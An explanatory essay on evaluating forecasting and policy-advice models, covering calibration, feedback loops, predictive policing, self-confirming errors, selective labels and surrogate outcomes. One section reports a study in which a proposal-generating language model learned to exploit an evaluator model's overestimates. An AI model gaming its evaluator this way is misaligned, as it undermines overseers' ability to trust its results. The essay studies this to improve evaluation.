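A calibration check would have caught the problem at the hospital, because the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing useful. If the model forecasts 50% survival for a group, and 50% survive both before and after, then using it has not changed the group's survival. Either the patients got the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment did not affect their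 survival.

The proof uses the same two-group setting. With more groups, the model could raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points for some of the patients who receive a forecast of 50% and lower it by ten for an equal number. The model would stay calibrated, and average survival would still be unchanged.

The result also holds only if everything else stays the same. In type B districts, 40% of jobseekers find work without coaching and 50% with it. If the ministry starts coaching there as a recession lowers both rates by ten points, 40% will find work, as a model based on earlier years would forecast. The model would look calibrated and useless, although only 30% would have found work without the coaching it prompted.

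More importantly for policy advice, the result applies to models that make one forecast per case from past outcomes. An adviser that makes two forecasts, 40% without coaching and 50% with it, can be right both before and after the ministry acts and still be very useful.

### When an accuracy alarm is false

A profiling system in the employment example might predict each jobseeker's risk of still being out of work after a year. Without coaching, the risk is 40% in type A and 60% in type B, and the AUC is 0.60. If the ministry uses these predictions to send coaching to type B, the risk there falls to 50% and the AUC drops to 0.55. The monitoring software then shows that the system has got worse, even though ten more people in every 100 in type B have found work.

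Automatic retraining could undo the gain. Suppose the software retrains the system whenever its AUC drops below 0.58, and the ministry coaches only districts with a predicted risk above 55%. The risk in type B is 50% in the new records because the people in them were coached. After retraining, type B no longer qualifies for coaching, so the ministry stops it and the risk returns to 60%.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study the same problem in a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients at high predicted risk, fewer of them return, and the high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are. The low-risk predictions can look more accurate than they are. Monitoring can therefore give false alarms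 and miss a real decline in the model's accuracy.

Looking only at people who received no help does not solve this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that doing so can increase false alarms, because untreated patients tend to be those with low predicted risk and doctors' trust in a model changes over time. In the coaching example, the untreated jobseekers would all be in type A, so their outcomes could not show whether the predictions for type B were still right.

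Feng and colleagues instead define accuracy separately for each action, such as how many of the patients predicted to return if they get no follow-up appointment would do so. A hospital can monitor average accuracy for all patients, average accuracy for each important group, or whether the model is overconfident about any kind of patient. The overall average is the easiest to interpret, but it can hide a decline in one group. Checking every kind of patient can reveal problems sooner, but an alarm may concern very few people, or a fault the model had from the start.

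To estimate these figures, the hospital needs some patients who did not get the treatment the model's predictions encouraged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes hold-out sets, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. This works like withholding coaching from a few districts by lottery, and it raises the same ethical objection.

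### What to record instead

The ministry needs the stored forecasts for every option, including no action, and a record of which option it adopted, when it acted and how closely it followed the advice. It should also record who saw the forecast, in case the forecast influenced people directly.

An adviser might forecast 50,000 infections with no action and 10,000 with restrictions. If the government imposes the restrictions and 12,000 people are infected, evaluators should compare that result with the forecast for restrictions, not the one for no action, and conclude that the adviser was 2,000 too low. They can't claim that the restrictions prevented 38,000 infections, because that figure depends on the no-action forecast, which nobody has checked.

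Without this record, the developers of a poor adviser could defend every false alarm by saying that the warning worked. If the record shows that the government did nothing, people didn't change their behaviour and 12,000 were infected, then the forecast of 50,000 was wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests separating cases in which doctors had no AI prediction, or treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. An AI system could then learn more from those outcomes than from ones its predictions had influenced. A ministry could do the same if it recorded whether officials had followed the advice. But confounding is likely here too, because officials may have rejected the advice for reasons missing from the records.

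Evaluators should also monitor employment and the allocation of coaching directly. A rise in employment after the adviser comes into use is weak evidence that its advice helped, because the economy may have improved anyway. But if coaching has moved away from certain districts and employment there has fallen, somebody should investigate, even if the adviser's accuracy has improved.

### Should advisers forecast outcomes that may never happen?

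Zezulka and Genin argue that predictions used to allocate help should usually be about the outcome under each available action, although they accept that ordinary forecasts sometimes work. They think an ordinary prediction is ambiguous because "this jobseeker is at high risk" could mean that she will struggle unless somebody helps her, or that she will struggle even with help. One official might therefore give her a course while another refuses her one.

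Zezulka and Genin illustrate the danger with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate as long as that continued. If doctors had sent these patients home because of it, many more might have died. A forecast of the patients' risk without hospital treatment would have shown doctors how much they needed it. Zezulka and Genin consider this kind of error less insidious than a self-fulfilling one, because the unexpected deaths would at least reveal the mistake.

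Separate forecasts also help officials who disagree about goals. In the coaching example, correct forecasts would be that 60% find work without coaching and 62% with it in type A districts, and 40% and 50% in type B. An official who wants to help the neediest districts would choose type B because only 40% find work there without coaching. An official who wants the largest increase in employment would also choose type B, because coaching adds ten points there and only two in type A. They could not learn from a list of recommended districts why they agreed, or what each would have to give up if they disagreed.

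Zezulka and Genin discuss critics who object that these forecasts are the hardest to make and check, because at least one of the outcomes will never happen. These critics would keep ordinary forecasts. Zezulka and Genin reply that statisticians now have methods, including doubly robust estimation, for estimating outcomes under different actions for particular kinds of people. They accept that these methods depend on there being no important hidden causes, and that outcomes will be difficult to estimate for policies nobody has tried.

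That is a fairly good answer about how to make the forecasts but a weaker one about how to check them, because an evaluator who uses the same methods and records can repeat the adviser's mistake. Still, keeping only the ordinary forecast would not make the missing outcome any easier to observe, and it would leave the ministry without a stated forecast to test if a lottery or a change of policy later produced the evidence.

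Ordinary forecasts are enough when the ministry's choice can't affect what they predict. World demand for the country's exports will be much the same wherever the coaching goes, so the adviser needs only one forecast of it, and evaluators can check that forecast in the usual way.

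## How retraining can preserve an error

In the last step of the evaluation loop, developers change the adviser to reduce the differences between its forecasts and the outcomes. In the coaching example, they have no differences to reduce, because the forecasts for type A with coaching and type B without it came true. The forecasts for the other two options were ten points too low, but the ministry adopted neither option, so there were no outcomes to compare them with.

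Retraining usually means choosing the forecasts that minimise a sum such as

the sum over districts of (forecast for the adopted option − outcome)².

This sum doesn't include the forecasts for type A without coaching or type B with coaching. Retraining could still change them indirectly, because a model uses the same parameters for many forecasts, so correcting an error in one can change the others. But here the sum is already zero, so retraining changes none of the forecasts. The adviser recommends the same districts and the ministry gets the same results. After ten years, the adviser has made 2,000 accurate forecasts, but its recommendations still leave four more people in every 100 out of work than necessary.

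This is a self-confirming error, a false belief whose resulting decisions produce only data that agree with it.

### Beliefs that fit everything anyone sees

The idea comes from game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes players who each make the best choice given what they believe about the others. Their beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way, but can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. No player sees anything that contradicts those beliefs, however often they repeat the game.

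The same kind of false belief can also lead a government to change course. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that a pattern in past data may break down once a government tries to exploit it, because people will change their behaviour. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces both problems to false beliefs about situations that have not yet arisen. Such an error is more likely to last if the government is too pessimistic about an untried policy, because it will never try the policy and find out. A government that is too optimistic will probably try it and be disappointed.

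### A central bank with the wrong model

The best-known application is to American inflation, which was low around 1960, climbed into the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. *The conquest of American inflation*, Sargent's summary of his 1999 book, attributes this history to policymakers' beliefs about the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

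A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a wrong belief can last. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

U = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, because people account for expected inflation when they agree on wages. The central bank wrongly assumes that unemployment depends on inflation alone. It estimates the relationship from past data and tries to minimise the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation.

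Inflation has averaged 5% for years, and people expect 5%. The bank can't control it perfectly, and the small misses take people by surprise, so unemployment is 4% in a year with 6% inflation and 6% in a year with 4% inflation. The bank fits a line to these data and gets

U = 10 − inflation.

If that line were right for every level of inflation, 5% inflation would be the best choice. The bank therefore keeps inflation at about 5%, and unemployment averages 5%, as the line predicts. The bank also believes that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10%. In fact, once people expected no inflation, unemployment would be 5% with stable prices.

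Sargent, Williams and Zha conclude in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* that a central bank that assumes its Phillips curve is constant will end up with self-confirming estimates. More data would make these estimates more precise but no less misleading.

Random variation doesn't help this bank, because its random misses produce the misleading line. An unexpected year of low inflation has a different effect from a lasting change that everyone expects. A ministry that reverses a few decisions by lottery could have a milder form of this problem. One unexpected year of coaching may not show what a permanent programme would do once employers and jobseekers had adapted to it.

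Economists disagree about how well the theory fits the history. Sargent and colleagues estimate that shocks in the 1970s led policymakers to misjudge the trade-off, which sharply raised inflation, and that policymakers' revised beliefs account for its fall by the 1980s. Primiceri (2005), in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, also blames mistaken beliefs, but in his model the self-confirming state has low inflation. High inflation occurs when policymakers underestimate both how persistent inflation is and the natural rate of unemployment, which is roughly the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. The 1970s are therefore reasonable evidence that wrong models can do serious harm, but weaker evidence that a self-confirming error caused that harm.

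Even the choice of regression can affect where retraining ends. In QuantEcon's lecture *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a model economy has different equilibrium outcomes depending on whether the government regresses unemployment on inflation or inflation on unemployment.

### Giving up after bad luck

A ministry can also make a self-confirming error from a reasonable start. Suppose it knows that its standard programme gets 50% of jobseekers into work, and it tries a wage subsidy in one district. The subsidy would get 55% into work on average, but district results vary by chance with a standard deviation of four points. The trial district therefore has about a one in ten chance of a result below 50%. In that case, a ministry that always adopts the option with the better record would drop the subsidy and never get a second result to correct the first.

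The opposite mistake, an overestimate, tends to correct itself. If the subsidy's true average is 45% but the first district happens to reach 51%, the ministry will keep using the subsidy, and later results will bring the observed average down.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Trying the subsidy in four districts would cut the chance of wrongly dropping it from one in ten to less than one in a hundred. But Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a decision-maker who experiments as much as seems worthwhile can settle permanently on the worse option. His example was a shop that doesn't know how many customers would buy at each of two prices. After enough poor sales at one price, the shop expects another trial to lose more profit than the information would be worth.

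### When officials override the adviser

Officials sometimes reject the adviser's recommendation, and this produces data on the other option. Those data can make the adviser worse.

Suppose that each year ten of the 100 type B districts are about to lose their main employer. In the second year, officials find extra money and coach these ten against the adviser's advice. Without coaching, 28% of jobseekers there would have been in work, and with it 38% are. In the other 90 districts, which get no coaching, the share is 41.3%. If the developers retrain the adviser on these results, and its records don't mention the employers, it will estimate the effect of coaching in type B as

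38 − 41.3 = −3.3 points.

The true effect is +10. The comparison adds the effect of coaching to the difference between the two groups of districts:

10 + (28 − 41.3) = −3.3.

This is confounding, because the threat of closure influenced both who got coaching and how many people were in work. The adviser used to forecast that coaching would have no effect in type B, and now it forecasts harm.

The table follows type B for five years. The developers retrain each year on the latest results, and the forecast for an option stays the same if that option has no new results. In the fourth year, the ministry stops the overrides.

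| Year | Districts coached | Without coaching: forecast, result | With coaching: forecast, result | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40%, 40% | 40%, none | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 40%, 41.3% | 40%, 38% | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 41.3%, 41.3% | 38%, 38% | −3.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 41.3%, 40% | 38%, none | −3.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 40%, 40% | 38%, none | −2 |

In the third year, the adviser's forecasts match the results for both options, yet its estimate of the effect is 13.3 points too low. An evaluator would probably find this match more convincing than the original record, which had no results for coaching in type B. More years of overrides would make the wrong estimate look more certain. If luck typically moves each district's share by four points, the standard error of the comparison falls from about 1.3 points after one year of overrides to about 0.7 after four.

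By overriding the advice, officials had raised employment by ten points in the threatened districts, where people needed it most. Those districts still did worse than the ones where officials had followed the advice, so the officials seemed to have poor judgement and the ministry stopped the overrides. The share of people in work in the threatened districts then fell back to 28%.

Developers can't assume that past decisions followed a simple rule. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe decisions in such organisations as a mix of institutional policy, priority categories and human discretion.

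Officials should therefore record why they overrode the adviser, but that is not always enough. All ten threatened districts got coaching, so the ministry has no uncoached threatened district from that year to compare them with. It could instead look for threatened districts in the records from before the overrides. If 28% were in work in those districts, the estimated effect would be 38 − 28 = 10 points, provided the economy had not changed much. Otherwise, the ministry would need to leave some threatened districts without coaching, ideally chosen by lottery.

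### Patrols that follow earlier patrols

Retraining can also preserve an error when the new data count what was found without adjusting for where people looked. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen, send officers there, and add the crimes those officers discover to the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the resulting feedback loop using an urn of coloured balls.

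Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, rather than at one half, and that value depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely in the long run, so the police could end up sending nearly every patrol to one area even though both have the same crime rate.

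If the rates differ even slightly, one area eventually gets everything. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. If x is the current share of red balls, the expected share of red among new balls is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)).

This is always less than x. At x = 0.5 it is 0.476, and at x = 0.3 it is 0.28. New balls therefore keep lowering the share of red, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it falls to zero. The system does pick the area with more crime, but their goal is to give each area patrols in proportion to its crime, which here would mean about 48% for A.

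Crimes that residents report enter the data no matter where officers patrol, so they weaken the effect but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run split of patrols between two areas, and ran simulations using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula gives about 60%. With discovered crimes alone, the simulations ended with every patrol in the first area.

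The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police ignore 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With a 10% discovery rate in both areas, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is then

- for A, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- for B, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

Without the correction, the system would add nine red balls for every black one. Ensign and colleagues point out that the correction is closely related to weighting each observation by the inverse of its probability, the method evaluators can use to compare a ministry's plans. They also used it to filter the inputs to PredPol, a commercial system, without changing the system's internal workings. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the predictions then appeared to fluctuate around the right ratio but were still noisy.

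All of this assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say their correction might fail as a result. The correction also works only if officers visit each area at least sometimes. It couldn't help the employment adviser, whose recommendations give type B no chance of coaching, so there is nothing to reweight.

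The employment adviser avoids this fault because it uses the share of people in work, which doesn't automatically rise when the ministry coaches more districts. If the ministry instead counted the coached people who found jobs to judge where coaching worked, it would make the same mistake as the police. Whichever type of district had received more coaching would seem to benefit more.

### Retraining only on accepted cases

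When people respond to a model's decisions, each new version changes the data that the next version learns from. Earlier research on performative prediction showed that repeated retraining can still converge to a stable model if people's responses are mild enough, for example by halving the distance to that model each round. A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would. It is not necessarily the best model, because a different one might lead to better outcomes for everyone.

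That result assumes that the developers see everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study selective labels, where developers see outcomes only for the people the model accepts. They prove that a single round of retraining on those cases can move the model as far from the answer that full data would give as its settings allow.

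Their proof uses a small example, which can be read as a bank whose applicants would all repay. Group 1 makes up 10% of applicants and group 2 makes up 90%. The model has a single setting, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It gives group 1 a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and group 2 the remainder. If the model were trained on every applicant's outcome, the best available setting would be 0, which gives both groups 50%. But at any higher setting the bank accepts only group 1. All of those applicants repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 4, the model now gives group 2 a 1.8% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

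The error in this example is extreme because the model is too simple to give both groups a high probability. But nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so the missing outcomes alone are enough to cause the failure.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them. For each one, the developers give a range for the probability of repayment, and the training penalises the model according to whichever end of the range is worse for it. If each update then lands within a distance κ of the full-data update, and full-data retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by η each round, the model eventually stays within

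κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, that distance is 0.2. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the process settles on any one model, only that it stays in this neighbourhood.

The guarantee is useful only if the ranges are narrow. To narrow them, the developers need a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change between similar people. If 80% of one kind of accepted applicant repay, and the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference, then applicants two units away have a chance between 50% and 100%. But the developers can't work out this limit from accepted cases alone, because two populations could be identical among the accepted and completely different among the rejected. They also need either an expert's judgement or some applicants whom the bank accepted at random.

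In a simulated lending market, the method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives. Reusing data from earlier versions of the model gave almost the same result as training on the latest accepted cases. A doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because a strict cut-off gives some applicants no chance of acceptance. When the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 random acceptances, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. With that estimate, the final distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.363, though the model's loss hardly changed.

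For the employment ministry, a district with coaching corresponds to an accepted case. The nearest evidence about coaching in type B comes from type A, and an expert would have to decide how different the two types could be. A cautious range might stop the adviser from becoming certain that coaching fails in type B, but it wouldn't show that coaching adds ten points there.

### Feedback from a truthful judge

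Developers often train language models on comparisons instead of outcomes. A judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. To train a policy adviser this way, an official who knows how a programme turned out could pick the closer of two predicted results. This can make an accurate adviser's forecasts worse, even though the official knows the true result.

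Consider a district where the share in work will be either 40% or 60%, with equal chances, depending on whether a factory closes. It will never be 50%. If it turns out to be 40%, a truthful judge will prefer a prediction of 50% to one of 60%. If it turns out to be 60%, the judge will prefer 50% to 40%. So 50% wins half its comparisons against each of the others, which also beat each other half the time. The usual training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, fits the probabilities so that

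P(first wins) = p(first) / (p(first) + p(second)).

If each pair of the three predictions is compared equally often, the best fit gives each prediction a probability of one third, including the one that never happens. The comparisons reward a prediction for being close to the result, even if it is unlikely to happen.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a small cube past an obstacle. Each push could end in one of 12 ways, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction, so they knew the exact frequency of each result. They first trained a small language model on such frequencies until its estimates of accident risk were off by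 only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

Training on a truthful judge's comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto results that none of the 80 runs had produced. Training on the actual outcomes put no more than 1.4 points on such results, and so did training on the same comparisons when it took account of the judge's rule. The comparisons therefore contained the necessary information, and the error came from interpreting them with the Bradley-Terry method. Collecting more comparisons didn't help, because the training moved the model toward the wrong target, which the researchers had calculated in advance.

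Some of these results were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen off the table but was also still on it. After the researchers removed the impossible ones, about 29 points still went to results that never occurred in that situation.

The damage to decisions was smaller than one might expect from these figures. The model now overestimated the risk of accidents, so under the old safety threshold it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold solved most of this problem, but required the outcome data that the comparisons were meant to replace. Without the impossible results, the average loss from keeping the old threshold was small.

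The experiment used one simulated task and one small model, and it left out the reference model that developers often use to limit how much training changes a model. But the training target depends only on the outcomes, the judge and the choice of pairs, so a larger model could have the same problem. A ministry that has real outcomes should train on them directly and keep officials' comparisons for matters of preference, such as which report is clearer.

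### Which proposals to test

When real outcomes are expensive to measure, developers can train an adviser on another model's predictions of how well the adviser's proposals would work. Lin, Wang and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), where the proposals were for improving the training of language models. They estimate that testing every proposal in a typical training run could cost over $16 million, so they had a second language model, the evaluator, use records of 100 real experiments to predict each proposal's gain. They then rewarded the model making the proposals when the predicted gains were high.

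With the records fixed, the evaluator's accuracy at ordering pairs of proposals fell from 72% early on to 37% by the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. The first model had learned to make the kinds of proposal that the evaluator overrated. For example, the evaluator rated a change to the amount of text processed in each training step as a clear gain, but the change did harm. That change's share of the proposals for one family of models rose from about 30% to 79%.

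Lin and colleagues then paused training three times to run some of the current proposals and add the results to the evaluator's records. In one version they ran the proposals with the highest ratings, and in another they ran a random selection. Each version used 200 real experiments in total. On new tasks, the average gain was 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte with the top-rated proposals and 10.84 with the random ones. Bits per byte is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

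Testing the top-rated proposals worked better because it caught overestimates before training could reinforce them. The first top-rated batch included seven proposals with the harmful change, and five of them made the model worse. The evaluator then marked the change down, and its share of proposals fell to 8%. The first random batch missed the change, so the evaluator kept rewarding it until the second batch exposed it. Its share still rose to a peak of 80% after that, because the first model was slow to adjust. Some of the gap between the two methods arose because the random selection also included a change that happened to help on one task but did harm on new ones.

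A ministry should be careful about copying this approach. Testing the policies the adviser rates highly can correct a forecast that is too optimistic, but it will rarely correct one that is too pessimistic, because the adviser won't rate that policy highly enough for anyone to test it. This matters less to Lin and colleagues, who needed the first model to make good proposals and could tolerate missing some others. It matters more to the employment ministry, whose most serious error is an underestimate, the forecast that coaching does nothing in type B.

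The laboratory also measured the result without each change, so every test showed the effect of a change. When the ministry coaches type A, it sees that 62% are in work, but not that 60% would have been in work anyway. Coaching all the top-rated districts would therefore not correct even the adviser's overestimate for type A.

### Why experienced reviewers grow confident

Having an experienced official review the adviser's recommendations may not catch these errors, because officials also learn from results, and often from the same incomplete ones. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that people remain sure of judgements that research has shown to be poor largely because they see how their choices turned out but seldom see what would have happened to the cases they rejected.

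Suppose an official interviews 100 jobseekers and picks 20 for a training course. If 70 of the 100 would find work without the course, and his choices are no better than random, about 14 of the 20 would find work anyway. If the course raises everyone's chance to 85%, about 17 will. After seeing 17 successes in 20, he may well conclude that he is good at choosing people, but his success rate also depends on how many applicants would have succeeded anyway and how much the course helps. Repeating this for more years would make him more confident without improving his choices.

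Einhorn and Hogarth also argued that people tend to look for cases that support their judgement and neglect those that could refute it. The official could learn much more from the 80 people he turned down, but he may never ask how they did.

In the coaching example, even the rejected cases would seem to support the reviewer. Suppose she approves the adviser's list every year and counts a district as a success if at least half its jobseekers are in work. All the type A districts succeed, with 62% in work, and all the type B districts fail, with 40%. She and the adviser appear to tell good prospects from bad ones perfectly, even though type A would have succeeded without coaching and type B would have reached the 50% needed to succeed with it.

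Her agreement with the adviser is therefore weak evidence that the advice is right, and her long experience does little to strengthen it. If the developers also train the adviser on her judgements, the two will agree even more, which will make their agreement weaker evidence still.

Reviewers can still help when they know something the adviser doesn't, as the officials did about the ten threatened districts. Before showing them the adviser's forecasts, the ministry could ask reviewers to write down their own forecasts of the results with and without coaching. It could then score these against trials and districts chosen by lottery, where results for both options are available. A good score would justify some trust in a reviewer. Confidence alone isn't enough, because it may come from years of seeing only the same half of the evidence as the adviser.

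## Few, late and substitute outcomes

A ministry that scores its adviser every year takes far longer than most officials would guess to learn whether the forecasts are any good, even when it can observe every relevant outcome.

### How little a short record shows

Suppose the adviser gives many districts a 70% chance of reaching the employment threshold, but only 60% of such districts actually reach it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this error with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluators need

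[1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 170

independent cases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 65% of the districts reached the threshold, the evaluators would need about 675 cases.

The ministry has 200 districts, but they share an economy, so they are not 200 independent cases. If the outcomes of any two districts have a correlation of ρ, an average over n districts is only as precise as an average over

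n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 districts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 200/20.9, or about ten. Having more districts would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also ten. At that rate, the evaluators would need about 18 years to collect 170 independent cases, even if every forecast were 70% and each year's economy were unrelated to the last.

Correlation is less of a problem when comparing districts that a lottery has assigned to different policies. A recession that lowers employment equally in both groups does not change the difference between them. A ministry can therefore use one year's lottery to learn the effect of coaching much faster than it can learn whether the adviser's forecasts are calibrated.

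The risk of rare disasters is even harder to estimate from outcomes. If each decision independently carries a risk r of disaster, the chance of 100 decisions without one is (1 − r)^100. This is about 5% when r is 3%, so a clean record of 100 decisions is still compatible with a risk of about 3% per decision. At the same 5% threshold, the highest risk compatible with a clean record is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions, so it takes about 3,000 decisions without a disaster to rule out a risk above 0.1%.

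A 3% risk of a large loss can outweigh a policy's visible benefits. Suppose a type of policy raises employment by one point 97% of the time and lowers it by 40 points the other 3%. Its average effect is harmful, at 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 40 = −0.23 points, yet a government that adopted 100 such policies would have about a 5% chance of seeing only gains. A record without large losses also does little to distinguish a safe adviser from a dangerous one. An adviser whose recommendations each carry a 1% risk of such a loss has a 37% chance of avoiding one over 100 decisions, and an adviser with twice the risk still has a 13% chance.

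### The record of a retired system

The coaching programme takes a year to produce a result, and many policies take much longer, but leading AI models are replaced within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, have training cut-offs at most five months apart. If the ministry moves to a new model every six months, it will have changed models twice by the time it can score the first year's forecasts. Over the 18 years needed to detect a ten-point error, the ministry would use 36 models.

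The ministry could keep the old version until the results are in, but it would be giving up better advice, and the old version may stop working. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a leading forecasting system that other researchers had described earlier that year, but they could not reproduce it because Google had withdrawn the news service it relied on.

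Evidence about the policies remains fully valid when the ministry changes its AI adviser. If a lottery shows that coaching adds ten points in type B districts, the ministry can give that result to every later version. The old questions and answers are also worth keeping as a back-test, though a new model's training data may include the outcomes.

Evidence about an old version's accuracy applies to a new version only if the two behave alike. Evaluators can check this before any outcomes are known by asking both versions the same current questions. When two forecasters answer the same questions, their average Brier scores differ by at most twice the average gap between their probabilities. If the new version's forecasts differ from the old one's by 0.03 on average, its score on those questions will be within 0.06 of the old one's. That is a wide margin for an adviser that scored 0.188. Agreement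 on ordinary questions also may not extend to unusual policies.

Online companies have a similar problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Developers often keep changing a feature during a long experiment, so the result reflects a sequence of versions, and nobody has settled how to estimate the effect of the final one. A ministry could at least evaluate the sequence of updates as a whole. If each of the last five updates did as well as its predecessor on live questions, the ministry would have some reason to trust the developer's sixth, though five is a small number.

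### Many governments, one model

If 20 governments used the same adviser, they could pool their records and have far more cases. Pooling helps less when the adviser's errors are more similar from country to country. By the same formula as for districts, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between countries, 20 governments provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Sharing a model also changes when mistakes happen. Suppose each of 20 governments has a 5% chance each year of following its adviser into a serious mistake. If the advisers are unrelated, about one government a year makes such a mistake, and the others can learn from it. If all 20 use one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the average number of mistakes is unchanged, but there is a 5% chance each year that all 20 governments go wrong at once. There is then a 60% chance of a decade without a mistake,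 which could make the model look very safe. With unrelated advisers, such a decade would be almost impossible, so everyone would soon know the true risk.

A shared error can also remove the evidence that would reveal it. A synthetic control is built from countries that didn't adopt the policy, so it can't be built if every country followed the same advice to adopt it.

Sharing has advantages, however. A fault that one government discovers can be fixed for all of them, and 20 governments that each ran a small lottery would learn much more than one could. To get these benefits, they would have to publish their results and avoid all adopting the same policy at once.

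### Using an early result in place of a late one

Evaluators who can't wait for the outcome they care about often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that takes its place. Doctors use the size of a tumour in place of survival, and education ministries use test scores in place of adult earnings. If the employment ministry's goal is lasting employment, the share in work after one year is also a surrogate.

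In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which this works:

P(late outcome | early outcome, policy) = P(late outcome | early outcome).

In other words, once we know the early outcome, knowing which policy a person received doesn't help to predict the late one. Suppose that in type B districts, 80% of people who are in work after one year are also in work after five, compared with 30% of everyone else. Coaching raises the share in work after one year from 40% to 50%. If Prentice's condition holds, the share in work after five years rises by

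(50% − 40%) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two requirements behind the condition. The policy must affect the late outcome only through the early one, and no hidden cause may influence both outcomes. The second requirement could fail if determined people are more likely both to find a job quickly and to be in work five years later. Some of the 50-point gap between 80% and 30% would then be due to determination. If coaching doesn't change determination, the true long-term gain would be smaller than five points.

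### Six quarters to estimate a nine-year effect

A single early measure will rarely capture everything a policy does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. The index is the late outcome predicted from a person's early results. The estimated long-term effect is the average difference in the index between people with and without the policy.

They tried it on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access and kept 1,040 as a comparison group. Researchers followed both groups for nine years, or 36 quarters. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

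Athey and colleagues then set Riverside's later results aside to see whether they could have estimated the effect sooner. They used data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted average employment over the nine years. They applied that formula to Riverside's early results and subtracted the comparison group's average prediction from the programme group's. The table compares this estimate with one that assumes the average effect so far would continue.

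| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was very close to the true effect of 6.4 points, while the effect measured up to then was nearly twice as large. The programme's early gains faded, and the index allowed for this because it was based on how much early employment tends to last. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), a re-analysis of the same experiment, found that adding earnings and welfare use to past employment brought the estimate closer to the true effect.

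The test was a little easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about two of its 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36).

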